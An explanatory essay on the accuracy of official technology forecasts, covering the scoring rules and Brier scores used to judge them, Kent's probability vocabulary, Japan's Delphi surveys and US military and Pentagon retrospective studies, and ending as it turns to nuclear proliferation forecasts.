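# How Accurate Are Official Government Forecasts of Emerging Technology?

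## What counts as an official technology forecast, and how is one scored?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material, technique or process will appear, how well it will perform and how quickly it will spread. This definition follows *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. A forecast is official if it is made by a government body or by a panel that a government has commissioned. Governments use such forecasts to decide which weapons to buy, which research to fund and which rivals to worry about. The practice became systematic after the Second World War. *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report by a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what research should follow.

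It is hard to find out how accurate these forecasts are because few agencies check. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know what biases they have. Outsiders who try to score the forecasts have to decide what each one claimed and what would count as its coming true.

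### Who makes them

The best-known American type is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford, 1993), by a former acting chairman of the council that produces NIEs, describes how the agencies pool all their information, secret and public, examine it together, estimate the likely trends, and record any disagreements. The system dates from the autumn of 1950, after US intelligence had failed to warn of the North Korean invasion of the South and then of China's entry into the war. The annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress, covers more topics in less depth, and may give a whole field of technology one paragraph.

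Von Kármán's committee is an early example of the commissioned expert panel, in which specialists meet, argue and write a report. The National Research Council lists several weaknesses of such panels: one forceful member can sway the others, irrelevant talk can influence the result, and the group may agree for the sake of agreeing. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by serving the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey to avoid these problems. The same experts anonymously answer a questionnaire in two or more rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. One RAND survey, published in 1964, asked participants to list breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Science agencies adopted the method, most persistently in Japan. However, the pressure towards consensus can hide a minority view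 that is correct.

An agency's schedule for its own programme, such as the year a defence ministry says a missile will enter service, is also a forecast, though people seldom treat it as one. The agency knows more about the work than any outsider, but it also has a reason to be optimistic, because an early date helps it win funding.

### What the forecast claims

A forecaster may mean that a technology is possible, that somebody will show it working, that somebody will deploy it, or that a particular actor intends to build it. These can be years apart. For weapons, the usual marker of deployment is initial operational capability, the date when the first units are ready for use, which may come long after a successful test.

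Claims of possibility are the easiest to get right and the hardest to refute. In March 1957 the US agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit by the end of the year, and Sputnik went up in October. Abbot Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior CIA estimator looking back on his own office's work, called this good estimating on very thin information. It was. But "could" made it a conditional forecast, a statement of what an actor could do if it chose to, as distinct from what it is likely to do. Had Moscow shelved the satellite, the estimate might have been just as correct and nobody could have shown it. (The same word later caused a long quarrel over missile forecasts.)

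Intentions are harder to estimate, and agencies have sometimes left them out. In a memorandum of 19 June 1950 on North Korea's capabilities, the CIA judged that the North could take limited objectives, including Seoul. According to Ford, the memorandum did not address whether the North intended to, despite objections from a few junior analysts who wanted a serious warning. The North invaded within a week. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained the difficulty with an invented airfield in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A briefing officer can state as fact that the airfield exists and how long its runway is. He can judge from the aircraft parked there that it is almost certainly military. If he adds that the other side will probably lengthen the runway, he is estimating something that no one may know, because the other side may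 not have decided.

Agencies do not always make clear which of these claims they are making. Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others before anyone could score them, but came true about as often. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

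### One forecast under four rules

In an invented example, a defence panel forecasts in 2000 that by 2020 the army will have in service a hand-held detector that identifies any of fifty listed germs within ten minutes. A prototype passes its field trials in 2020, but the first army units don't receive the detector until 2024. The timing error, actual date minus forecast date, is plus four years, but whether the forecast counts as correct depends on the scoring rule.

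| Rule | What the scorer checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Realised by the date | Was the detector in service by the end of 2020? | Miss |
| Realised eventually | Is it in service on the day of scoring? | Miss if scored in 2022, hit if scored in 2025 |
| Realised within a window | Did it enter service within a set number of years either side of 2020? | Hit with a window of five years, miss with three |
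| Technology readiness level | How far up a nine-step scale was it in 2020? | About level 7 against a forecast 9, so partly realised |

The readiness scale comes from NASA and runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in actual use.

Each scoring rule has its own bias. "Realised by the date" puts a detector that arrives late, in 2021, in the same class as one that never arrives. "Realised eventually" favours the forecaster, since scores can only rise over time and a forecast with no end date can never fail. A fixed window favours short forecasts, because a four-year slip is a fifth of a twenty-year horizon but most of a five-year one. Readiness levels do separate a near miss from a forecast that was far off, but the scorer needs inside knowledge of the programme, which is missing for a rival's secret weapon. The realisation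 rate, the share of forecast technologies later judged to exist fully or in part, therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) notes that differences in method can make the findings of separate groups impossible to compare.

Real forecasts can also be right under one scoring rule and wrong under another. In March 1953 the US agencies estimated that a Soviet field test of a thermonuclear device was possible by mid-1955. The test came in August 1953. The estimate was correct if mid-1955 is treated as a deadline, but wrong if the forecast date had to be within a year of the test, because it was nearly two years late. Smith wrote that his office had been either good or bad, depending on how one looked at it.

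None of the rules accounts for technologies that arrived but that the forecast never mentioned, so a panel can score perfectly on its list and still miss the most important one.

### Scoring probabilities

The rules above treat a forecast as a yes or no, but few forecasters are that sure. The standard measure for stated probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

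Suppose the panel had given four technologies probabilities of arriving by 2020: 90 per cent, 60 per cent, 20 per cent, and 70 per cent for the detector. The first two arrived on time and the others did not. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49, which average to a Brier score of 0.175. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. If the panel had rounded its forecasts to yes, yes, no and yes, it would have been right three times out of four but would also have scored 0.25, because the squared gap for the one wrong answer is 1.

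Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but writes *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of that expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

At that minimum the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), so scores from different subjects are not comparable. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) illustrate this with a fair coin and a shuffled deck in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. The best possible forecaster of coin flips averages 0.25. The best possible forecaster of whether the top card is an ace averages about 0.071 (the paper mistakenly gives 0.077). The second forecaster's score is lower only because the subject is easier to predict.

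Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a panel is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events it rates at 70 per cent will happen. Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, and it is not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts a 10 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which days will be wet. Useful forecasts also need discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not.

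Calibration and discrimination can both be measured on real intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian unit whose analysts attached numbers to their judgements. The mean Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have scored 0.240; the analysts' discrimination lowered that by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. That is a strong result, though Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against comparing it with scores from other studies, largely because some events are harder to predict than others. The questions were also mostly political, with horizons of about a year or less, so the results are poor evidence about forecasts of a technology twenty years off.

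### Kent and the meaning of "probable"

Most official forecasters express likelihood in words instead of numbers, and people can interpret the same words very differently. In March 1951, Kent's board judged a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". When the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, he said about 65 to 35 in favour. The man was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

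Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of phrases and their probabilities. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6; "probable" 75, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50, give or take 10; "probably not" 30, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7, give or take 5. No phrase covered the range from 12 to 20 per cent. Kent left "possible" out of the table because he wanted to reserve it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He banned "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and similar phrases.

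Some of Kent's colleagues resisted an agreed vocabulary. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians." The poets argued that he was giving language a bogus precision, and that in a speculative field a writer can convey only a general sense. Kent thought this was defeatist, but he conceded that many readers are poets too and won't notice a careful writer's choice of terms. He gave up on the agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates.

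The record since then supports Kent's diagnosis. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff put a plan's odds of success at about 30 per cent but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. The evidence on Kent's remedy is mixed. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in some of its products. It surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied, and Marchio (2014) reports in *If the Weatherman Can* that most of those favoured the numbers. The present American rule, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives probability ranges for seven terms, including 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 5 to 20 per cent for "very unlikely", but does not include "possible". Yet a former analyst, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should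 Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the scheme.

### Smith's case against a box score

Audiences always asked Smith what share of the NIEs' judgments had proved correct. He had once tried to calculate it, during the reviews that the agencies ran from 1955 to 1962, and in 1969 he explained why he thought such a figure was impossible to produce and not worth having.

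His first objection was the volume of judgements. The agencies had produced some 1,200 to 1,500 NIEs since 1950, containing at least 25,000 separate judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people, each checking one judgement a day, would keep pace. That is slightly too few, because 25,000 judgements over nineteen years is about 1,300 a year, which would take six people working 250 days a year, still a small staff.

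Wording troubled Smith more. A forecaster who calls an event "possible" can claim to have been right if it happens. Smith took "probable" to mean about 60 per cent, and asked whether such an estimate is 60 per cent wrong if the event fails to occur, or wholly wrong if the event never had a chance. He also asked whether a forecast of 500 missiles is in error if 510 appear. Numerical probabilities and precisely worded questions solve most of these problems. A 60 per cent forecast of something that fails to happen scores 0.36, and over hundreds of forecasts one can check whether events rated at 60 per cent happened about that often. If a question sets a date and a tolerance in advance, it is clear whether 510 missiles counts as an error. Smith's own article shows that a forecast that a named weapon will appear in a given year is easy to score once that year has passed. Answering a senator who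 had accused the agencies of underestimating Soviet weapons, he listed seven systems that they had forecast and gave the dates on which six had appeared. The seventh, a missile carrying several separately aimed warheads, was not due until 1970 at the earliest. The agencies had forecast jet medium bombers for 1953, and the bombers appeared in 1954. They had forecast a missile defence for 1963 to 1966, and it began operating in 1968. Smith concluded that the forecast dates had usually been too early. He chose the systems himself, so his list cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

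Old, vaguely worded forecasts can still be scored, at least roughly. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) asked readers to estimate the probability each forecast's author had in mind, while separate raters judged whether the event had happened. The readers agreed fairly well, though one reader's estimates averaged 71 per cent and another's 62 per cent on the same texts.

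Numerical probabilities only partly solve the problem of tone. In the NIE of 19 September 1962, the estimators discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba, but never wrote even that it would "probably" not. Robert Kennedy nevertheless remembered being told "without reservation" that it would not, and Smith conceded that the text as a whole had given that impression. He thought the estimators had wanted to convey that the move was unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for, and supposed that scorers would have marked even that as wrong. A figure of 20 per cent would have made the doubt plain and scored 0.64, better than the 0.90 for 5 per cent, but it would still have left out the advice to prepare.

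Easy judgements are a subtler problem because they can inflate the average. Smith guessed that most of the 25,000 judgements were right, and compared the resulting average to a major-league team's record against a scrub side. Scorers can rate difficulty in advance, as Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest. But Smith also imagined a clause from about 1958 reading "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship", a terrible error that hardly anyone then would have questioned. A fixed list of questions would miss such an error because it includes only what somebody thought to doubt.

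A forecast cannot be scored if its outcome is unknown, and often nobody learns, for example, whether a foreign leader was in trouble. Mandel and Barnes could not determine the outcome of about a fifth of their numerical forecasts, mostly because the event was not clearly defined. More precise questions would make some of these scorable, but they would not help with conditional forecasts whose condition was never met. Smith thought there were many of these, and Lehner and colleagues left them out of their study.

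A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts, which makes it hard to score. Smith imagined an event that really did have a 60 per cent chance of happening, but that American policy prevented because of the estimate. He called the estimate entirely right, then asked, "or was it?" Stating the forecast as a probability does not solve the problem, since the scorer still records that the event did not happen. Adding the condition "if the United States does nothing" produces another conditional forecast that nobody can check. The National Research Council proposes judging a forecast by whether the decisions based on it turned out better than they would have without it. This would give credit to a successful warning, but the scorer would have to know what would have happened if nobody had given it.

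## How often do long-range forecasts by science and defence agencies come true?

Published success rates for technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 76 per cent. A consultancy working for the Pentagon produced the low figure, and two scientists at a US Army laboratory produced the high one. They checked different forecasts and disagreed about whether a forecast counts as correct if the technology arrives on a different date. Japan has the longest official record, and its success rate of about 70 per cent is near the top of the range largely because of how the judges assessed the forecasts.

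### How Japan's surveys work

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971, looking some thirty years ahead. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that the first survey covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses, and that the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 topics. A topic is usually one sentence describing an achievement, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine", which the 1992 respondents expected by 2003. For the twelfth survey, in 2024, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that now runs the survey, set up eight specialist panels, which chose about 836 topics reaching to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents (2024). Researchers and research managers rate each topic's importance and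 Japan's standing in the field, and say when they expect it to be achieved. The median answer is the forecast date.

The second round of the questionnaire changes few of the dates. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that in the tenth survey the median date moved for only about a fifth of topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half the topics, to around five years. Most of the movement was in topics that had late dates or concerned technologies entering general use. The second round therefore mainly produces agreement, which is not evidence that the agreed date is right.

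For the ninth survey, in 2009, NISTEP had twelve panels go back over the topics from the first five surveys and sort each one into "fully realised", "partially realised" or "not realised". Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent had come true fully or partly. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because it is often hard to say when a topic came true, so a topic expected in 1985 that arrived in 2008 counted the same as one that arrived on time.

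The panels gave partial credit generously. They marked a topic "partially realised" if some part of it had come true, or if it had come true from some viewpoints but not others. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that the panels thought had arrived more than five years early, and all thirteen were only partially realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. Another was that human efforts would "facilitate a balance in the heat budget of the earth", which respondents had expected by 2016 and which a panel marked as partially realised at the end of 2009. For a topic like that, the verdict can hardly mean more than that some relevant work was under way.

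### Why later surveys scored lower

It is fairer to compare surveys the same length of time after each was conducted. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, did this in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, which reports the state of each survey's topics about twenty years later.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
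|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts fully realised fell each time, from 28 per cent to 10. The share fully or partly realised rose from 64 per cent to 84, then fell to 71, stayed there, and fell to 68, so the combined figure alone does not show the decline in full realisation.

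The institute attributes the fall in the share of fully realised topics to a change in the kinds of topics surveyed. Later surveys had more topics about understanding a phenomenon or a technology coming into widespread use, and fewer about developing a technology. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels tended to mark such topics "partly realised". This explanation is probably true, but it doesn't account for the whole fall. The share of development topics fell the most, from 37 per cent of the first survey to 27 per cent of the fifth. Even if every fully realised topic in the first survey had been a development topic, and development topics had kept succeeding at the same rate, the change would have lowered the fully realised share only from 28 per cent to about 20.

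The expected dates changed much more. Topics that respondents expected to see relatively soon made up 24 per cent of the first survey and under 2 per cent of the fifth. Yokoo notes that topics with early dates generally came true more often, so this shift could in principle account for the whole decline. The fit is imperfect, because the second survey had the largest share of near-term topics, 32 per cent, but a lower rate of full realisation than the first. Even so, the decline is weak evidence that Japanese experts became worse forecasters, since they were mostly answering harder questions. The institute adds that respondents had rated the few fully realised topics from the fifth survey as important, whereas many important topics from the first survey had failed.

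### Which topics failed

Forecasts in fields close to daily life, such as health, the environment and security, had high combined rates of full and partial realisation. Forecasts in information and communications technology had a high rate of full realisation. Those in transport and energy had low rates on both measures.

The panels also recorded why topics failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and its share grew with each survey. In medicine and health it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, and in some of these it was the main obstacle. Other topics failed because there was little demand for them. One was programming by voice, which respondents in 1977 expected to be in practical use by 1996. Another was scrambled electronic newspapers broadcast to subscribers,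 which respondents in 1987 expected to be widespread by 2001.

In electronics and communications, experts often foresaw a need correctly, but a rival technology met it first. The 1992 respondents forecast a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, for 2004, but another technology took its place. Alexey Sukharev of HSE University in Moscow, who co-wrote a 2026 study of Japan's transport forecasts, thinks such substitutions may explain many of the errors in medium-term predictions. For instance, experts struggled to foresee that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones.

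Some forecast developments stayed about as far away from one survey to the next. In 1977 respondents expected practical methods for preventing the spread of cancer through the body by 1993. The forecast moved to 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey (the topic appeared under two fields), 2002 or 2005 in 1987, and 2007 or 2011 in 1992. The 2009 survey forecast a drug for 2023 and its general clinical use for 2032. Taking the earlier date each time, the goal was always 14 to 17 years away. Yokoo says that forecasts in these surveys normally fall 15 to 20 years out, which suggests that respondents facing a hard problem may have given the customary answer for "not soon" rather than an estimate based on progress.

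In 2022 NISTEP had the Institute for Future Engineering repeat the exercise with 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes how staff first searched press releases and news reports for evidence. If that did not settle the matter, they asked NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists with experience of the surveys then made the final judgement. The realisation rate was again about 70 per cent, even though the list included 147 topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had marked as failures. NISTEP published its own report on the reassessment, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

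Searching for documentary evidence was better than relying on a panel's opinion, but the categories still recorded only whether a topic had come true and, for failures, why, not the year in which it came true. A topic could be rated "partly realised" if its definition was unclear but it had been achieved to some degree, so forecasters could get credit for vague wording that should have counted against them.

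### Military forecasts for 2020

The 76 per cent figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described the warfare of 2020 and took 81 statements from them, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each scientist rated only statements within their own expertise, so each statement had between four and ten judges.

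A statement scored 1 if, by 2020, a system in any technologically developed country had passed its tests (readiness level 8 out of 9), was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require deployment, on the grounds that armies often wait for a war before they field a new weapon. Judges sometimes disagreed. For example, one gave 0 to the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, while six gave 1. In such cases Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

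The average score was 0.76. Statements about information (sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while those about physical things (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Kott and Perconti counted every statement scoring at least a half as correct, 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct, a gap that would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When they counted only statements scoring above a half, the figures fell to 32 and 27, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance rose to about one in thirty.

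They also reported higher accuracy by two other measures, with 81 per cent of statements scoring at least a half and 89 per cent pointing to a direction of research that was still active and had made significant advances. The 89 per cent figure is nearly worthless as a test of forecasting, since a technology can be under active research for fifty years without ever working. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti still give 76 per cent "or better", depending on the definition, and argue that such forecasts can guide NATO's research spending.

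Very little of this, however, is a record of official forecasts. Of the five sources, one was an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. Another was a magazine article, and two came from think tanks: a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, which works mainly for the Pentagon. Only the Army After Next project, carried out by a group of Army officers, was a government forecast in the ordinary sense, and some of its dates were 2025. It supplied 14 statements. O'Hanlon supplied 33 and the novel 12. (Some statements came from more than one source.)

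The choice of forecasts also affected the score. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything purely naval or aerial, and forecasts that were too vague to judge or too secret. They also removed caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be possible by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be available. This penalises cautious forecasters when the technology fails to appear, but credits them with a confident prediction they did not make when it does.

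Some of the statements contradict one another. One is that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another is that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy an enemy aircraft. Two statements about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. Both pairs are in the category of weapons fired at visible targets, which has only nine statements and the lowest average, 0.50. If one statement in each pair was bound to fail, the category could not have scored more than about 0.78. Part of the weakness in forecasting physical technology therefore comes from disagreement between forecasters. Yokoo says that panels in Japan's surveys also sometimes listed incompatible technologies as alternative futures.

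Still, other data also show that forecasts about information technology were more accurate. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a private think tank, had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation that reviewed the exercise, Albright's panel of eight experts from industry and universities judged fewer than half the forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent were correct in computers and communication, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. Albright suggested that computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling in 1967, so a forecaster could simply extend the trend.

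### The Pentagon's study

The low figure comes from work for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against. The Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected published forecasts, kept those with a date and a checkable event, and looked up what had happened. Fye and colleagues published the first-stage results, based on about 310 checked forecasts. In 2012 the consultancy extended the work to 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. It found 2,092 specific enough to judge and reached a verdict on 1,055 of those, or about half, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

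Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 per cent of the time. Longer forecasts succeeded 14 per cent of the time, even though they were allowed larger errors.

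Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than methods based on opinion, and the larger sample gave the same result. But methods were not assigned to questions at random, so the success of trend methods may partly reflect the subjects people use them on. A forecaster can extend a trend only where somebody has been measuring one, which is more likely in computing than in, say, cancer treatment. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

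Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, found the same. Mullins, who had worked on the earlier studies, used 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents that included UN reports, NASA studies and Kahn and Wiener's book. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion. Accuracy did not differ significantly between forecasts of ten years, eleven to twenty years, and more than twenty. That may be because the sample also covered population, energy and the economy, which often change more slowly than technology. The result still suggests that long forecasts lose much of their accuracy within about the first ten years.

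A forecast commissioned by the US Army also scored near the bottom of the range. The National Research Council published the forecast, STAR 21, in 1992, and a team at the National Defense University reviewed it in 2008. About a quarter of the predictions were right on target, according to Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*. Others were too optimistic, too conservative or wrong. The Council's panel was right about the speed of computers and about biosensors, which are detectors that use biological molecules. It expected too much of electromagnetic guns and automatic target recognition, and too little of computer memory. Lyons and colleagues do not give shares for the other groups, so we cannot tell how many predictions would have passed a looser test.

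### From 14 per cent to 76

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Novel, magazine, think tanks and Army, 1990s, for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Yokoo | Japanese Delphi surveys, 1971 to 1992 | Wholly or partly true by 2009, whatever the forecast date | About 70% |
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000 | "Good and timely", in a panel's judgement | Under 50% |
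| Lyons and colleagues | Army's STAR 21, 1992 | "Right on target" after about 15 years | About 25% |
| Fye and colleagues | Mixed published sources, more than ten years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon, either side of the date | 14% |

Most of the gap between the first and last rows could come from how the studies treat dates. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2003. Fye and colleagues would count a twenty-year forecast for 2020 as a success only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026, so an arrival in 2003 would be a failure.

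Suppose 100 forecasts were made in 2000, all for 2020. Seventy-six of the technologies arrive at an even rate by 2020, and the other 24 arrive at an even rate over the next twenty years. Kott and Perconti's rule gives a score of 76 per cent. The window rule counts only the technologies that arrive within six years of 2020, about 23 before and 7 after, so it gives 30 per cent. In this example, changing the rule alone lowers the score by 46 points, about three-quarters of the 62-point gap between the two studies.

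The even rate is an assumption. If most of the technologies had arrived close to 2020, the two rules would have given similar scores. That would mean the forecasters were good at predicting dates, but evidence from Fye and colleagues indicates that long-range forecasters are not. Japan's surveys also suggest this. Yokoo reports that in each of the first five, 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that respondents had dated later than the twenty-year assessment had already come true by then, at least in part. A window rule would count many of those as failures.

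Partial credit, by contrast, makes almost no difference to Kott and Perconti's result. Only ten of the 81 statements had a score other than 0 or 1. Their counts imply that between 56 and 59 statements were entirely true, so the score without partial credit would be about 70 per cent. The effect is much larger in Japan, where 10 per cent of the fifth survey's topics were fully realised after twenty years and partial credit raises the figure to 68 per cent. The rate of full realisation was lower than the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found.

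The remaining difference probably arises because Kott and Perconti required only a working system somewhere in the world, whereas Fye and colleagues say they tested whether a technology had reached the level of adoption the forecaster named. The studies also covered different horizons. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their 14 per cent refers to forecasts of 11 to 20 years, while Kott and Perconti looked at 20 to 30. To settle the question, a comparison would need to apply both scoring rules to the same set of forecasts.

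Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who commissioned the Mullins study, doubted that any of this work can teach much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that the old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. The forecasts also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated laypeople at the time, to show how hard the questions were. The Pentagon researchers compared their forecasts with random guesses and found that six of the eight methods did better, but Muehlhauser finds their model of a random guess unconvincing.

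He also shows how much judging a forecast depends on interpretation. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

These objections are strong reasons to doubt the precise percentages but weaker reasons to doubt the ordering, because studies with different forecasts, judges and rules have found that information technology forecasts do better and that dates are hard to get right.

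### What the lists left out

None of the percentages above accounts for technologies that the forecasts never mentioned. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because a country may first encounter an unforeseen technology in an enemy's hands. To measure these omissions, a researcher has to list the technologies that mattered by the target date and look for each one in the old forecasts.

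Lyons and colleagues informally assess the accuracy of STAR 21, the Army's 1992 forecast. The panel correctly predicted an "information explosion", but did not anticipate the impact of the Internet and the World Wide Web, international fibre-optic links, or the spread of personal computing devices and wireless technology. These were a large part of what changed in the fifteen years after 1992. The panel foresaw much faster computers, but not how people, including soldiers, would use them.

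Japan's surveys anticipated networked services better than STAR 21 did. The 1971 respondents forecast a worldwide real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. The 1992 survey included an electronic library that people could search and browse, and a computer network on which members of the public could share a virtual space, both forecast for 2005. None of these topics includes the word "Internet", and some of the dates were too early, but the services are recognisable. Lyons and colleagues suspect that STAR 21 did worse partly because of how its panels divided the work. The panels assessed each science separately, whereas the networks came from solid-state physics, microelectronics, fibre optics and computing developing together.

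Japan's surveys were least accurate in the life sciences. In 1992 respondents expected 46 life science topics, nearly half of those in the field, to come true after 2010. By the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them had come true at least in part. In energy and space, where respondents had also expected long waits, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo takes this as a warning against assuming that a goal that seems distant will take a long time to reach, and says that Delphi surveys are generally unsuited to predicting sudden advances.

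Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, is the best-known example. The sixth survey's questionnaire went out shortly before Dolly was announced in February 1997, and respondents expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Experts in 1971 had been much closer, forecasting a technique for producing genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. The topics are not identical, but over 26 years of further research, the expected date for this kind of cloning moved from three years after the Dolly announcement to eighteen years after it.

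The topic was on the list, so strictly speaking this was not an omission. But the organisers publish a median, which does not reflect how early the earliest answers are. Yokoo thinks the cloning forecast shows how the method can lose the view of a far-sighted minority. If a few respondents had expected success within a year or two, the published date would have been much the same.

The case also shows that the usual score is a poor measure of surprise. The cloning forecast is a success under the rule that Japan's panels used, because the technique existed well before 2015, but a failure under the rule of Fye and colleagues, which allows an eighteen-year forecast a leeway of a little over five years. The technique arrived eighteen years early.

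## Did intelligence agencies foresee who would get nuclear weapons, and when?

Forecasts of nuclear weapons should be easier to score than most forecasts in the surveys, because a country's first test has a date and other countries can usually detect it. American agencies began making such forecasts in 1946. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution history of these forecasts, finds that every country that went on to build nuclear weapons had been named as a suspect. But the forecasts also named many countries that never built them, and the predicted dates were often wrong.

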